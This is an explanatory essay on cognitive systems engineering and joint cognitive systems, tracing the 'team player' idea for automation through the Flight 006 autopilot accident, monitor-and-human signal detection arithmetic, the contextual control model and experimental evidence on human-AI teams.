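# Joint cognitive systems and automation as a team player

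## Where the idea came from

Cognitive systems engineering is the study and design of systems in which people and machines do cognitive work together, such as monitoring a process, diagnosing faults and deciding what to do. It developed in the early 1980s, largely from research on nuclear power and other industrial control, and researchers later applied it in cockpits, operating theatres and space operations. They treat the people and machines as one system and judge a machine by how it affects the system's performance. Around 1990, some of them began advising designers to make automation a "team player".

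An accident from the field's early years shows the kind of trouble they had in mind. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747SP flying from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board, was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific. The autopilot was flying, and a linked computer system held the altitude and moved the throttles to keep a set speed. The crew had to watch the instruments and step in if something went wrong. When light turbulence made the speed vary, the system moved the throttles back and then forward again, but the outermost engine on the right wing did not speed up with the other three.

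In its *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructs the next few minutes from the flight recorder. With one outer engine giving no thrust, the aircraft tended to swing and roll to the right. Pilots correct for this mainly with the rudder, but the autopilot on this aircraft did not use the rudder. It could only turn the control wheel to the left, which moves surfaces on the wings, and it turned the wheel further as the imbalance grew. At 10:12:30 the wheel was about 7 degrees to the left, and some forty seconds later it was at about 20 degrees. Meanwhile the aircraft stayed almost level, leaning about 3 degrees to the left, so anyone who looked only at its attitude would have seen little wrong. At 10:13:43 the wheel reached 22.9 degrees, the most the autopilot could apply.

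After that the right wing began to drop, to 23 degrees by 10:14:33 and to 64 degrees by 10:14:50. The captain was concentrating on the dead engine and the falling airspeed, and he switched the autopilot off so that he could lower the nose faster by hand. In the seconds after 10:14:50 the control wheel went back to centre, and the aircraft rolled onto its back and lost more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. He regained control at about 9,500 feet, after he came out of cloud and could see the horizon. The dive seriously injured two people and tore large pieces off the tail. The airline's manual did not class the loss of one engine in cruise as an emergency.

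Automation is any machine or program that does work by itself that a person would otherwise do. An agent is any party, human or machine, that acts in the work with some initiative. In this scene, the captain was an agent, and so was the autopilot, because it turned the wheel further without being told to each time. Calling the autopilot an agent doesn't imply that it has wishes or understanding. Supervisory control is work in which a person sets goals for automation, monitors it and steps in when needed. Immanuel Barshi, writing on aviation, describes a person who controls a machine directly as in the loop and a person who supervises automation as on the loop. Someone on the loop has to be ready to take over, which is hard if they don't know that they will soon need to.

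The NTSB gave the probable cause as the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor his flight instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. There are good reasons for that finding. The instruments worked, the first officer had warned the captain about both the speed and the bank, and the captain never used the rudder.

But a designer can ask why the first unmistakable sign of trouble in those four minutes came after the autopilot had reached the limit of what it could correct. David Woods of Ohio State University and Nadine Sarter of the University of Illinois studied airline pilots and their automation through the 1990s. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) describes the general pattern, with engine trouble among its examples. Automation can compensate for a problem silently, a point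 they take from the psychologist Donald Norman. The crew stays unaware until the automation nears its limit, and then takes over late and unprepared. In a well-coordinated human crew, they point out, the person at the controls would remark on how much effort it was taking to hold the aircraft straight. Nobody can know what the captain of Flight 006 would have done with such a remark, but the term "team player" gets its meaning from this comparison with a competent colleague.

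### What changed around 1980

Autopilots were not new in 1985, but much more work had come to resemble that crew's. That year Woods, then at the Westinghouse research centre in Pittsburgh, described two developments in *Cognitive Technologies*. The first was that more automatic control had moved people away from the perceptual and motor skills of manual control and towards monitoring, planning and managing faults. An operator in this position spends long stretches with little to do by hand, and then has to diagnose a process that the automation has been running.

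The second development came from artificial intelligence. Researchers had begun to build expert systems, programs that reproduce some of a specialist's judgement and deliver a conclusion, such as a diagnosis or a ranked list of possible diagnoses. In the typical session that Woods describes, the user starts the program, which controls what data the user collects for it and then produces a solution. The user may ask for an explanation before accepting or overriding the solution. People at work were therefore dealing with two kinds of automation, one that acted on the process and another that offered decisions about it.

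Gordon Baxter's *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, a 2011 handbook entry, traces the field to problems that became apparent as computers spread through industry in the 1970s. Large-scale computerisation made systems more complex. Organisations deployed the new technology badly, and failures followed. Baxter gives the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania as an example. Designers also relied on models of these systems that were mostly linear and treated the person as a fairly simple processor of information.

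Some of the field's methods come from the aftermath of Three Mile Island. Sanderson's *Understanding Cognitive Work* (2017) describes how Erik Hollnagel, O. M. Pedersen and Jens Rasmussen, in a 1981 report from the Risø laboratory in Denmark, tried to make sense of operators' performance in nuclear plants. They had event reports, interviews and recordings from training simulators, but no common way to interpret them. They developed a procedure in which each step is more abstract than the last. The analyst first puts the records of one event on a single timeline, in the operators' own professional terms, then redescribes each action in more formal language, for instance as a strategy for gathering information. Next, the analyst compares many such cases to find recurring patterns, and finally removes the details specific to the plant to produce a general account of what competent operators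 do. Hollnagel told Sanderson that they meant this as a practical tool for engineers. It was first used to decide how to train operators.

Human factors, the discipline that fits equipment to the people who use it, has long been concerned with design-induced error. Woods and Sarter date that concern to studies of the 1940s in aviation and regard it as one of the discipline's basic contributions. But Hollnagel and Woods (1999), in *Cognitive systems engineering*, a reprint of the 1983 paper that launched the field of that name, objected that traditional studies of people and machines operated mainly on the physical and physiological level. Such methods can establish whether a person can read a dial or reach a switch. They would have found little to fault on Flight 006, because the control wheel was in front of the captain and the autopilot switch was within his reach. But he also needed to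 understand what the position of the wheel meant while he was busy with something else, and a study of legibility and reach does not test that.

Hollnagel and Lind held that neither control theory (the mathematics of keeping a process on target) nor human factors could deal with systems as complex as those industry was now building. They hoped that combining the older disciplines with cybernetics and artificial intelligence would help, which is roughly what the new field went on to attempt.

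### From control rooms to team players

In their 1983 paper, Hollnagel and Woods gave this attempt a name and a unit of study. They proposed describing people and machines by their cognitive functions, meaning how they use knowledge about themselves and their surroundings to plan and adjust their actions. They noted that operators work with a mental model of the machine. The machine also embodies an image of its operator, because every design rests on assumptions about what the user knows and will do. A designer's job is to make that image match how real users think as well as what they can physically manage.

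In a 1985 article, Woods presented the argument to readers in artificial intelligence. He criticised programs that give users finished answers and asked designers to build and evaluate the joint cognitive system, meaning the people and machines as a single system that pursues goals and controls a process.

Rasmussen and his colleagues at Risø pursued a parallel line of work, studying the constraints that a plant or other workplace puts on the people who run it. In 1990 and 1992, he and Kim Vicente published principles for displays that show those constraints. Vicente turned much of Rasmussen's approach into a textbook in 1999. Woods, Hollnagel and their colleague Emilie Roth leaned more towards watching practitioners handle realistic problems. Sanderson warns against overstating the difference, since the two groups share a history and several theoretical commitments.

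The language of teams came from several sources. In September 1990 the German, British and American air forces held a workshop on teamwork between pilots and electronic crew members, the second in a series. Wright Laboratory published the proceedings in 1992 as *The Human-Electronic Crew: Is the Team Maturing?*

The phrase that caught on, "team players", is in the title of a NASA report, *Making intelligent systems team players* (Malin, Schreckenghost and colleagues, 1991). The report examined programs that NASA was developing to manage faults in space systems as they happened, and it offered case studies, design recommendations and a list of questions for further research. Jane Malin worked at the Johnson Space Center and Debra Schreckenghost at the MITRE Corporation, and Woods was a co-author. A companion volume for designers, with the same title, aimed to explain what being a team player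 means for an intelligent system and how to design one.

In *Grounding explanations in evolving, diagnostic situations*, Johannesen, Cook and Woods point out that people diagnosing faults on flight decks, in space operations, in anaesthesia and in chemical and nuclear plants generally have to do so while the process keeps running, and keep the system intact in the meantime. The crew of Flight 006, for example, had to keep flying while they thought about the engine. A program that helps with diagnosis therefore has to fit in with whatever else people are doing at that moment. Even a correct answer may be of little use if it arrives at the wrong time or takes too long to understand.

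In *Design for Interaction Between Humans and Intelligent Systems During Real-Time Fault Management*, Malin, Schreckenghost and Thronesbery (1992) of the NASA group concluded that designers should see the user as one subsystem in a larger architecture of "human and computer agents". On this view, designers first have to work out what information the agents need from one another to coordinate, and then design the screens and controls as a separate step.

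Through the 1990s the best-known evidence came from airliners. Woods and Sarter drew on surveys, incident reports, conversations with pilots and instructors, and simulator sessions. They listed questions that pilots asked about their automation, such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" They also quoted a definition of an agent as a program whose interface is so obscure that the user has to think of it as a quirky but powerful person. Analysts were then attributing about 70 to 75 per cent of aviation mishaps at least partly to human performance, and the usual responses were to blame either the pilots or too much automation. Woods and Sarter thought both responses were mistaken. They saw failures of coordination between crews and machines, and they thought that shifting the blame from pilots to designers would be no progress.

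In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) named two properties that designers must build in from the start, observability and directability. They thought many joint systems worked at all only because resourceful people made up for uncommunicative machines. The psychologist Gary Klein and his co-authors, including Woods, took the comparison with human teams further in papers of 2004 and 2005 that gave common ground a central place. The work of Klein, Woods and Norman has since reached people outside aviation. *Principles of Collaborative Automation* (2020), a talk for software developers, draws on all three for advice about the tools that programmers build for themselves.

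Hollnagel and Woods gathered two decades of this research in *Joint Cognitive Systems: Foundations* (2005) and *Joint Cognitive Systems: Patterns in Cognitive Systems Engineering* (2006). In 2011, Baxter treated the two books as the settled statement of the field. The second book proposes general laws about how people and technology work together, which Hollnagel and Woods inferred from successes and failures in many industries. How far these laws hold beyond those cases is an empirical question, as Woods had accepted in the title of a 1998 commentary, *Designs are hypotheses about how artifacts shape cognition and collaboration*.

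Observability is how well people can see what a machine is doing, why, and what it will do next, in relation to the process it acts on. Directability is how smoothly people can redirect a machine's activity as conditions and priorities change. Common ground is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that the parties share and keep updating as they work.

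## What counts as a joint cognitive system

Applying the idea of a joint cognitive system to a real workplace requires deciding what makes a system cognitive and where the system ends. Hollnagel and Woods changed what they meant by "cognitive" between the early 1980s and 2005. They offered a rule for choosing a system's boundary but never claimed that only one boundary is correct.

### From knowledge to control

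In the early papers, a cognitive system acts intelligently because of what it knows. Under the definition John Flach quotes in *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’*, the system pursues a goal, works by manipulating symbols and can look at a problem in more than one way. It uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to plan and modify its actions. Hollnagel and Woods thought that a person obviously met this definition, that machines did so "potentially if not actually", and that a person and a machine regarded as a whole definitely did.

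Their 2005 book, *Joint Cognitive Systems: Foundations*, defines a cognitive system more briefly, as one that can modify its behaviour on the basis of experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends" (quoted in Bade, 2008, *Cognitive systems*). Entropy here means disorder, and an anti-entropic system counteracts it, for example by keeping an aircraft from drifting off course or a heated building from cooling down. The book therefore defines a cognitive system by what it does, which is to keep control by adapting its behaviour. Control doesn't have to produce anything, and one of the book's examples is a line dancer keeping her balance.

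Sanderson explains that a joint cognitive system consists of a cognitive system and either another cognitive system or an object or rule that the joint system uses in its work. Examples include a pilot with a checklist and two machines that adapt to each other.

The later definition is easier to apply. An observer can check whether a system keeps a process steady through disturbances, and whether it does better after a bad experience, without first deciding whether a machine knows anything. Dropping the reference to symbols still looks right, since a neural network doesn't obviously manipulate symbols in the sense AI researchers meant in 1983. The definition also covers an airline or a hospital ward, where no one person holds all the knowledge. Hollnagel and Woods (2005), in *Joint Cognitive Systems*, meant their methods to apply at every scale from one person with one machine to a whole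 organisation.

But a reader now learns less from the word "cognitive", because many simple devices keep something steady. Failures are also harder to explain. The early definition gave designers specific questions to ask, such as whether the machine had any knowledge of its own limits. On Flight 006, the aircraft stayed nearly level for most of the four minutes before the dive, so someone who checked only whether the autopilot kept control would have seen no problem until quite late. Asking what the autopilot could detect and report about its remaining authority would have revealed the problem at the design stage.

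### Drawing the boundary

Under the book's rule, an analyst includes something in the joint cognitive system if it matters for the purpose of the analysis and the system can control it. Things that matter but that the system can't control belong to the environment. Flight Safety Foundation (2022) guidance further divides what lies outside the system into things the system has to coordinate with and a wider context it can at best influence over a longer period.

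Hollnagel pictured the possible boundaries for an airliner as the layers of an onion. Harris (2013), in *Distributed Cognition in Flight Operations*, stresses that choosing a layer only sets the unit of analysis and doesn't determine where the system ultimately ends. Flight 006 shows how much the choice of layer matters.

Suppose the analyst wants to know how the aircraft came to roll over, and draws the boundary around the captain and the aircraft, including its autopilot. The wheel and rudder are then inside the system, and the turbulence is part of the environment. The division of control between the captain and the autopilot stands out at this scale. The autopilot could turn the wheel up to 22.9 degrees but couldn't use the rudder, which was available to the captain but went unused. An engineer would consider giving the autopilot control of the rudder, or showing the crew how close the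 autopilot was to its limit.

If the system includes the whole crew and the airline, the first officer's warnings about speed and bank are part of how it keeps control, and the analyst has to ask why they didn't change what the captain did. The airline's manual was a given for the captain, but the airline can rewrite it, so the system now controls the decision not to class the loss of one engine in cruise as an emergency. It exercises that control over months, though, and the dive was over within minutes.

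Widening the boundary to include air traffic control brings in other aircraft. Flight 006 fell through altitudes where controllers might have placed other traffic. Keeping its path clear is one of the system's functions if the controllers are inside the boundary, but a matter of luck if the boundary stops at the airline. With the controllers inside, it matters how soon one could learn of the fall and move other aircraft away. But an analyst working at this scale will probably never look at the angle of the control wheel, so a wider boundary isn't always better.

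The boundaries of a joint system also move when the work changes. Controllers now choose routes for crews and keep aircraft apart, and "free flight" is a proposal to let crews do both themselves. Hollnagel's *Flight decks and free flight* concluded that free flight would considerably change both the boundaries of the joint systems and the demands on control. He wanted people to understand those changes before studying the effects on pilots' performance.

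### Control and the time available

If control is what makes a system cognitive, analysts need a way to describe how much control a system has. Hollnagel had published one, the contextual control model, in 1993. He thought that models in which an operator works through a fixed series of mental steps couldn't explain how flexibly people behave. In his model, a person has a repertoire of possible actions and a stock of plans, rules and habits for choosing among them. How they choose depends on the situation and falls into one of four modes. *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, by Stanton, Ashleigh and colleagues, describes the modes as follows.

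In scrambled control, the person acts urgently and without a plan, perhaps in a panic, and makes the most errors. In opportunistic control, they're short of time or knowledge and act on the most noticeable cue or out of habit. This mode also includes trying things out on an unfamiliar problem. In tactical control, they follow known procedures and plan a little way ahead. In strategic control, they look further ahead, think about higher-level goals and consider what has to be true for each action to work.

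People move between control modes mainly according to how much time they think they have. Someone in scrambled control who does the wrong thing ends up further from the goal with less time left, which can make them more scrambled. A correct action brings the goal nearer, so the remaining time seems longer and they can plan again. How much time they think they have depends on the actual time available, the speed of the process, their skill, the support they get from their organisation and the design of the interface.

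On this model, the captain of Flight 006 probably passed through several modes very quickly. Handling an engine failure in cruise is a tactical task. Concentrating on the falling airspeed without reading the other instruments looks opportunistic, and he could hardly have planned far ahead just after the aircraft rolled onto its back. A remark about the wheel at 10:12:30 would have given him more than two minutes in which to stay in the tactical mode.

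Stanton and colleagues tested the model with 24 teams of four, who ran a simulated gas network for about an hour. Each person managed one area and had to keep its pressure between 10 and 38 bar while demand changed without warning. Changes to the overall flow carried heavy financial penalties, so the teams did best when they coordinated. A researcher then watched the videos and assigned each minute to one of the four modes. Hollnagel had predicted that people would mostly move one step at a time along the scale. Only five of the 280 mode changes skipped a step, compared with about 115 expected if the teams had picked their next mode at random.

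The difference is large, but the method may have produced some of it. A coder who works through a video in order, with an ordered scale, will tend to record gradual change as a move to the neighbouring category. A second coder checked three of the 24 recordings and mostly agreed with the first, which shows that trained people can apply the scale consistently but doesn't rule out this tendency. The experiment measured the modes and the moves between them, but not how much time people thought they had, so it supports the ordering of the modes better than it supports Hollnagel's explanation of why people change mode.

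### Neighbouring ideas

Distributed cognition is the view that knowledge and thinking are spread across people, tools and the representations they share. Its vocabulary is nearly the same as that of joint cognitive systems. Hutchins, its best-known advocate, argues in *The Cognitive Consequences of Patterns of Information Flow* that the whole flight deck is a cognitive system. He studies how information moves and changes form. In an earlier paper, which Harris summarises, he looked at how a crew works out and remembers its target speeds using its own long-term memory, printed cards, movable markers on an instrument and procedures. Hutchins treats the remembering as something that all of these do together.

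An analyst of joint cognitive systems might study the same crew to find out whether it can hold a safe speed when the wind shifts or someone has set a marker wrongly. Harris uses both ideas in one paper. They can still lead to different conclusions, because a crew might pass information around perfectly but act on it too late.

Harris describes a sociotechnical system as people, equipment and organisational structures, together with the formal processes for doing the work and the informal social processes that help or hinder it. An airline is a sociotechnical system and can also be a joint cognitive system. But one person using one tool can be a joint cognitive system even when no organisation is involved.

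Analysts of human-machine systems ordinarily start with the person and the machine as two components and study what passes between them, usually treating the person as responding to what the machine presents. Hollnagel and Woods start with the pair acting together on a process, which they call co-agency, and see the person as actively looking for information. The same equipment can be studied either way. Woods held that agents, their artefacts and the outside world can't be understood by studying each separately and combining the results. Sanderson concludes that researchers need to study qualified people facing realistic demands with the tools of their trade. This approach is worth the effort only if the whole behaves differently from its parts, which has to be established by evidence.

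### Four hard cases

A plain thermostat doesn't meet the early definition, since it has no plans and no knowledge of itself. The 2005 book is less clear. Under the wording that Bade quotes, a cognitive system must modify its behaviour on the basis of experience. A plain thermostat resists disorder, but it doesn't qualify because it always follows the same rule. Sanderson quotes another passage from the same book, in which a cognitive system is "a simple system capable of anti-entropic behavior". That wording seems to include the thermostat. The stricter version is more useful, because it separates the plain thermostat from one that learns when a household gets up.

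In *The cognitive agent*, the philosopher Vakarelov treats cognition as a solution to a series of design problems, the first of which is how a system can persist at all. Even a learning thermostat falls short by this standard, because it does nothing to keep itself going.

A blind person walking with a cane forms a joint cognitive system with it, though the cane alone isn't a cognitive system on any of these definitions. The cane is part of the joint system only while it is in use. Hollnagel and Woods would call the walker's relation to the cane an embodiment relation, in which the artefact extends the body and amplifies what the person can do. The walker attends to the kerb and hardly notices the handle. Hollnagel and Woods contrast this with a hermeneutic relation, in which the artefact interprets the world for the person, and the person knows the world mainly through that interpretation.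 A phone that describes the street aloud would be an example. The walker and phone also form a joint cognitive system, but if the description is wrong, the walker may have no other way to find out.

Suppose someone asks a chat assistant for the tax return deadline and writes down the answer. The assistant is an artefact used in the person's work, so the pair technically qualifies. But a single question and answer involves hardly any process to control and gives neither party an occasion to adapt. It makes more sense to draw the boundary around the job of filing the return, which takes weeks and involves receipts, forms and perhaps an accountant. The assistant is then a small part of that system, in a hermeneutic relation to the tax rules.

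A coding agent is a language-model program that edits and runs software by itself. If a programmer leaves one running overnight, it may try a change, see a test fail and try something else. This is adapting based on experience, so the agent and the tests can count as a joint cognitive system even while the programmer is asleep. Whether the system also includes the programmer depends on the purpose of the analysis. She can be left out if the purpose is to find out whether the agent can get the tests to pass, but she and the eight hours when she couldn't correct anything must be included if the purpose is to find out whether the company ships working software.

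The part of the rule about control also matters here. Suppose the agent's password opens the customer database too. The programmer may not have thought of the database as part of the job, but the agent can change it, so a safety analysis has to include it.

### Can an analyst excuse anything?

An obvious objection is that an analyst who chooses the system's boundary can choose the result. The maker of a new machine that performs badly can widen the system until the fault lies in the customer's training, and an airline can narrow it to the crew alone when the crew looks bad. Steven Shorrock, a safety specialist at the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, seems to concede that the analyst chooses the boundary. *Setting the Scene* (Shorrock, 2021) lists as an axiom that a system is a social construct, as are its boundaries, purposes and causes.

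One answer is that analysts choose the boundary but not what each part can control. The autopilot on Flight 006 couldn't move the rudder, wherever analysts draw the boundary. Analysts can also state the purpose, the boundary and the measure of control before they collect data, and keep them fixed while they compare designs, so that a result can count against the machine they hoped to defend. If they suspect the choice of boundary matters, they can repeat the analysis with the boundary one layer further out and report whether the conclusion changes.

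This is a good answer for experiments but a weaker one for accidents, because investigators know the outcome before they choose a boundary, and the rule doesn't stop them from choosing one that suits them. They can at least publish their reasons, so that others can try a different boundary.

### Xu's framework for AI

Air traffic controllers and AI researchers still use the idea of a joint cognitive system. The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations has issued guidance titled *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024). Wei Xu and his colleagues at Zhejiang University in China have produced the most developed recent version of the idea. The review *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024) traces their version back to Woods's 1985 article.

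Xu and Gao (2023), in *Applying HCAI in Developing Effective Human-AI Teaming*, describe a person and an AI system as two cognitive agents that form one joint cognitive system, in which the person has final authority. They combine Hollnagel and Woods's theory of joint cognitive systems with Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is around them, understands it and predicts what will happen next. Xu and Gao apply the same three steps to the AI. The two agents exchange what they perceive, understand and predict, and they share decisions and control.

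Xu and Gao apply this to driving. The six levels of the standard driving automation scale describe how much the vehicle can do. Xu and Gao propose that the driver and the vehicle reallocate the work between them as conditions change. They hope this will free the driver from a supervisory role they consider unsustainable.

*Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (Xu, 2025) mainly adds a detailed description of the machine's side. In the 2005 book, an artefact could be as simple as a pair of scissors, but in Xu's account the machine should recognise the person's physical, mental and emotional state and adapt to it. Xu also extends the framework to "joint cognitive ecosystems", such as a road network in which many driver-car pairs must coordinate with one another and with traffic control. This resembles Hollnagel's onion, with more attention to how systems on the same layer affect each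 other.

Hollnagel and Woods developed their theory largely in reaction to models of people as information processors, but Xu's framework applies such a model to both the human and the machine. This gives designers a concrete idea of what to display. It also brings back the question of whether the machine understands anything, which analysts could leave open under the 2005 definition.

The evidence is still thin. *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reviews almost ten years of the group's work. They report that a car display built on these ideas, which showed what the AI perceived and predicted, helped drivers adjust their trust to conditions such as traffic density. But they say nobody has yet worked out the best way to transfer control between person and machine, or how an AI should adapt to a person's mental state in real time. They also have little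 long-term data and no clear way to move from the laboratory to ordinary use.

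## Why judge the whole and not the parts

A company that wants to know whether a diagnostic program is any good can run it on a few hundred old cases and count the correct answers. It can give its technicians the same cases. Both tests are cheap, and nobody has to decide where a joint cognitive system begins and ends. Woods and his colleagues thought that the two scores still wouldn't tell the company how well its technicians would find faults once they had the program in front of them. Their argument goes roughly like this:

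1. People and machines change each other's behaviour when they work together.
2. So nobody can read their joint performance off the scores that each gets alone.
3. So designers should design and evaluate them as one system.

People and machines change each other's behaviour. Having a program to consult changes which readings a technician looks at, and a program that depends on the technician for its data gets worse data when the technician is in a hurry.

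But mutual influence doesn't by itself make the whole unpredictable. A car's engine and gearbox affect each other, and an engineer can still estimate the car's top speed from bench tests of each. For 2 to follow from 1, the influence has to be large and depend on things that the separate tests leave out, such as how busy the person is or who looks at a case first. That could be true of only some kinds of work.

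The recommendation in 3 also assumes that designers have some say over these things. Woods thought they had a great deal, and called the organisation of the human and machine components "a critical determinant" of how the whole system performs. Separate tests are still useful. If the program is right one time in three, the company should find that out before involving any technicians.

### A machine that gives answers

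In 1985, Woods described an imaginary expert system that gave the user a solution to accept or override. Its builders cared mostly that it was usually right.

Such a program needs somebody to read the gauges, type in the values and carry out the decision. Designers generally left these chores to the user because automating them was extra work. Woods describes the person as an interface between the machine and its environment. The user gathers data for the machine and filters out its bad solutions.

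Designers noticed that users often resisted these programs, but they treated acceptance as a separate problem from performance. One proposal was to let physicians enter the facts they considered important even if the program didn't use them. Woods thought that resistance was very often a symptom of a problem in how the program and the user worked together, such as the program controlling the whole exchange.

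Filtering is hard because the program typically produces several possible diagnoses, each with a number for its likelihood, and the user must decide whether to act on the most likely one or on a less likely one that would be much worse to miss. The numbers may not help much, because the methods that produce them often justify only a ranking. The gap between scores of 80 and 60 might not mean the same as the gap between 60 and 40, even though the two look equal on the display.

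The user is responsible for the outcome and has, in principle, the authority to overrule the machine. Woods doubted that this authority was real in practice, since the user can only accept or reject what the machine offers. He warned of a double bind. Some users will reject everything, perhaps after finding grounds for calling the machine unreliable. Others will stop deciding, because the consequences of a mistaken override would be too serious for them. A technician who wrongly overrules the program has to explain why she ignored it, but if she follows it and is wrong, she can point to the printout. People who refer a problem to a human specialist, by contrast, generally hand over both the authority and the responsibility.

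She could protect herself by working out her own diagnosis first and comparing the two. This takes skill, which she keeps up only by practice, and the program now does most of what she used to practise on. She and the program would also be doing the same job, when they might do better by contributing different things. Woods quotes a complaint that a program for laying out integrated circuits does the whole job except for the last five wires, which the engineer is supposed to fix. He doesn't know why the program put anything where it did, so he has to rethink the problem from the beginning.

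Woods took his idea of good advice from studies by Alty and Coombs of people advising other people about computers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser took control, asked for particular facts, thought for a while and announced a solution with little explanation. This usually solved a problem, but often not the one the user had. In the better sessions, an experienced user and a specialist shared control and spent time working out what the problem was. Woods wanted machines to support that kind of conversation. For example, a program could comment on the user's own plan, warning that a step had an unmet precondition or an awkward side effect.

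These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they don't establish how often it occurs or how much harm it does. Woods left readers to judge how typical his imaginary machine was. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians working with a diagnostic expert system. We can also examine the argument by writing down a simple joint system and doing the arithmetic.

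### Two decision makers in series

In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) modelled an arrangement common in factories, cockpits and power plant control rooms. An automatic monitor watches a process and raises an alert when something looks wrong. A person who has been doing other work then examines the data, confirms or dismisses the alert, and acts. The two are decision makers in series, because the person's decision comes after the machine's and depends on it.

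They used signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signal from noise. It treats how well a detector distinguishes faults from normal cases separately from the detector's threshold, which is how much evidence it needs before reporting a fault. Lowering the threshold catches more faults but also causes more false alarms.

Suppose a monitor catches 90 per cent of faults and raises false alarms on 10 per cent of normal cases. A person looks only when alerted, and confirms 80 per cent of the true alarms and 20 per cent of the false ones. Together they catch 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of faults, and they act on a false alarm in 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent of normal cases. If the person is busy and checks only half the alerts, the pair catches 36 per cent of faults.

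However skilled the person is, this pair can't catch more than 90 per cent of faults, because the person never looks at a fault that the monitor missed. The person removes false alarms but also dismisses some real faults. Suppose instead that the person watches every case too, with the same rates of 80 and 20 per cent, and that either can raise the alarm. A fault now escapes only if both miss it, which happens 0.1 × 0.2 = 2 per cent of the time. But a normal case passes without an alarm only if neither raises a false one, which happens 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of the time.

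| Arrangement | Faults caught | False alarms on normal cases |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 90% | 10% |
| Person checks every alert | 72% | 2% |
| Person checks half the alerts | 36% | 1% |
| Both watch everything, and either can raise the alarm | 98% | 28% |

The sums assume independence, meaning that the person recognises faults equally well whether the monitor caught or missed them, and that the skipped alerts are a random half. This is often unrealistic. A loose sensor that causes the monitor to err may well mislead a person who reads the same sensor, and then a second look helps less than the table suggests. Sorkin and Woods allowed for this by modelling the person and the monitor as observing partially correlated signals.

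Designers usually set the threshold to give the monitor the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods's main result was to show that this setting will not give the best performance for the pair. In the invented example, suppose that 10 cases in every 1,000 are faults. The monitor then raises 9 true alarms and 99 false ones, and the busy person has time to check 54 of these 108 alerts. If the designer makes the threshold stricter, the monitor might catch 80 per cent of faults, with false alarms on about 4 per cent of normal cases. Tested alone, it looks slightly worse, because its miss rate and false alarm rate now add up to 24 per cent instead of 20. But it raises only about 48 alerts, the person has time to check them all, and the pair catches 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of faults, up from 36.

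In real work, the share of alerts that people check also depends on what they think of the machine. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* notes that users tend to disregard aids that are less than perfectly accurate, even when the advice might help. They have good reason to disregard a monitor that raises 99 false alarms for every 9 true ones. Woods also concluded from the series model that a person should treat the monitor's output as evidence to weigh alongside other evidence. He added that this evidence quickly loses its value if the monitor is biased towards or against reporting a fault, even when the monitor is sensitive.

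The same monitor and the same person can catch between 36 and 98 per cent of faults, depending on how they work together, so their separate scores aren't enough to predict the joint result. But anyone who also knew the arrangement, the share of alerts checked and how far the two parties' errors overlap could predict it by multiplication. Step 2 therefore holds in a modest form. Joint performance may be quite predictable, provided that someone has measured how the parties interact, which can only be done in the joint system.

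### What experiments with AI found

The model can't establish how real pairs perform. The best evidence on that in 2024 came from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) that statistically pooled many experiments. They went through 5,126 papers and found 74, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. These papers reported 106 experiments and 370 comparisons.

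The meta-analysis combined these different tasks using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large effect), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). On the measures the experimenters chose, somebody who could have picked the better party and let it work alone would have got better results on average.

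Woods expected a similar result in 1985, when he wrote that a person paired with his imaginary adviser was unlikely to beat the machine alone and might do worse. The systems in the meta-analysis closely resemble his example, since in more than 95 per cent of them a person made the final decision after getting the AI's input. But the result doesn't confirm his diagnosis, because the experiments recorded how well the pairs did, not why. A participant who ignores good advice out of dislike for computers lowers the score just as much as one caught in a double bind.

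Results also varied widely around the average. When the person was better than the AI alone, the pair beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that used the same interface and pool of participants for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time and the pair 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time and the pair 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

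This is a problem for the strong form of step 2, because separate tests reveal which party is better alone, and that turned out to be a strong guide to whether the pair would do better than its members. A company with two test scores and no joint trial could make a reasonable guess about the pair, but it could not be sure, because much of the variation in Vaccaro and colleagues' results remained unexplained.

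Some of the remainder seems to come from how people and machines work together. The meta-analysis found no significant effect from showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, two of the most popular ideas for improving these systems. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the same 74 papers for whether participants found out afterwards if they had been right. Explanations were associated with gains over the better of the human or AI alone in studies that gave this feedback, and with losses in studies that didn't. That makes sense, since people can hardly learn which explanations to believe if they never find out how a case turned out. But the studies also differed in other ways, and the overall evidence for feedback is tentative.

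The evidence on whether the clinician or the AI should assess a case first is mixed. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises pooled results from 52 health care studies, which favoured clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment over those who worked in a sequence of hand-offs. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot customised for collaboration, which found no significant difference between giving clinicians the AI's opinion before their own and giving it afterwards. The two groups beat clinicians with conventional resources by 9.9 and 6.8 percentage points respectively. The order of work may therefore matter less than the series model suggests when the person examines every case anyway.

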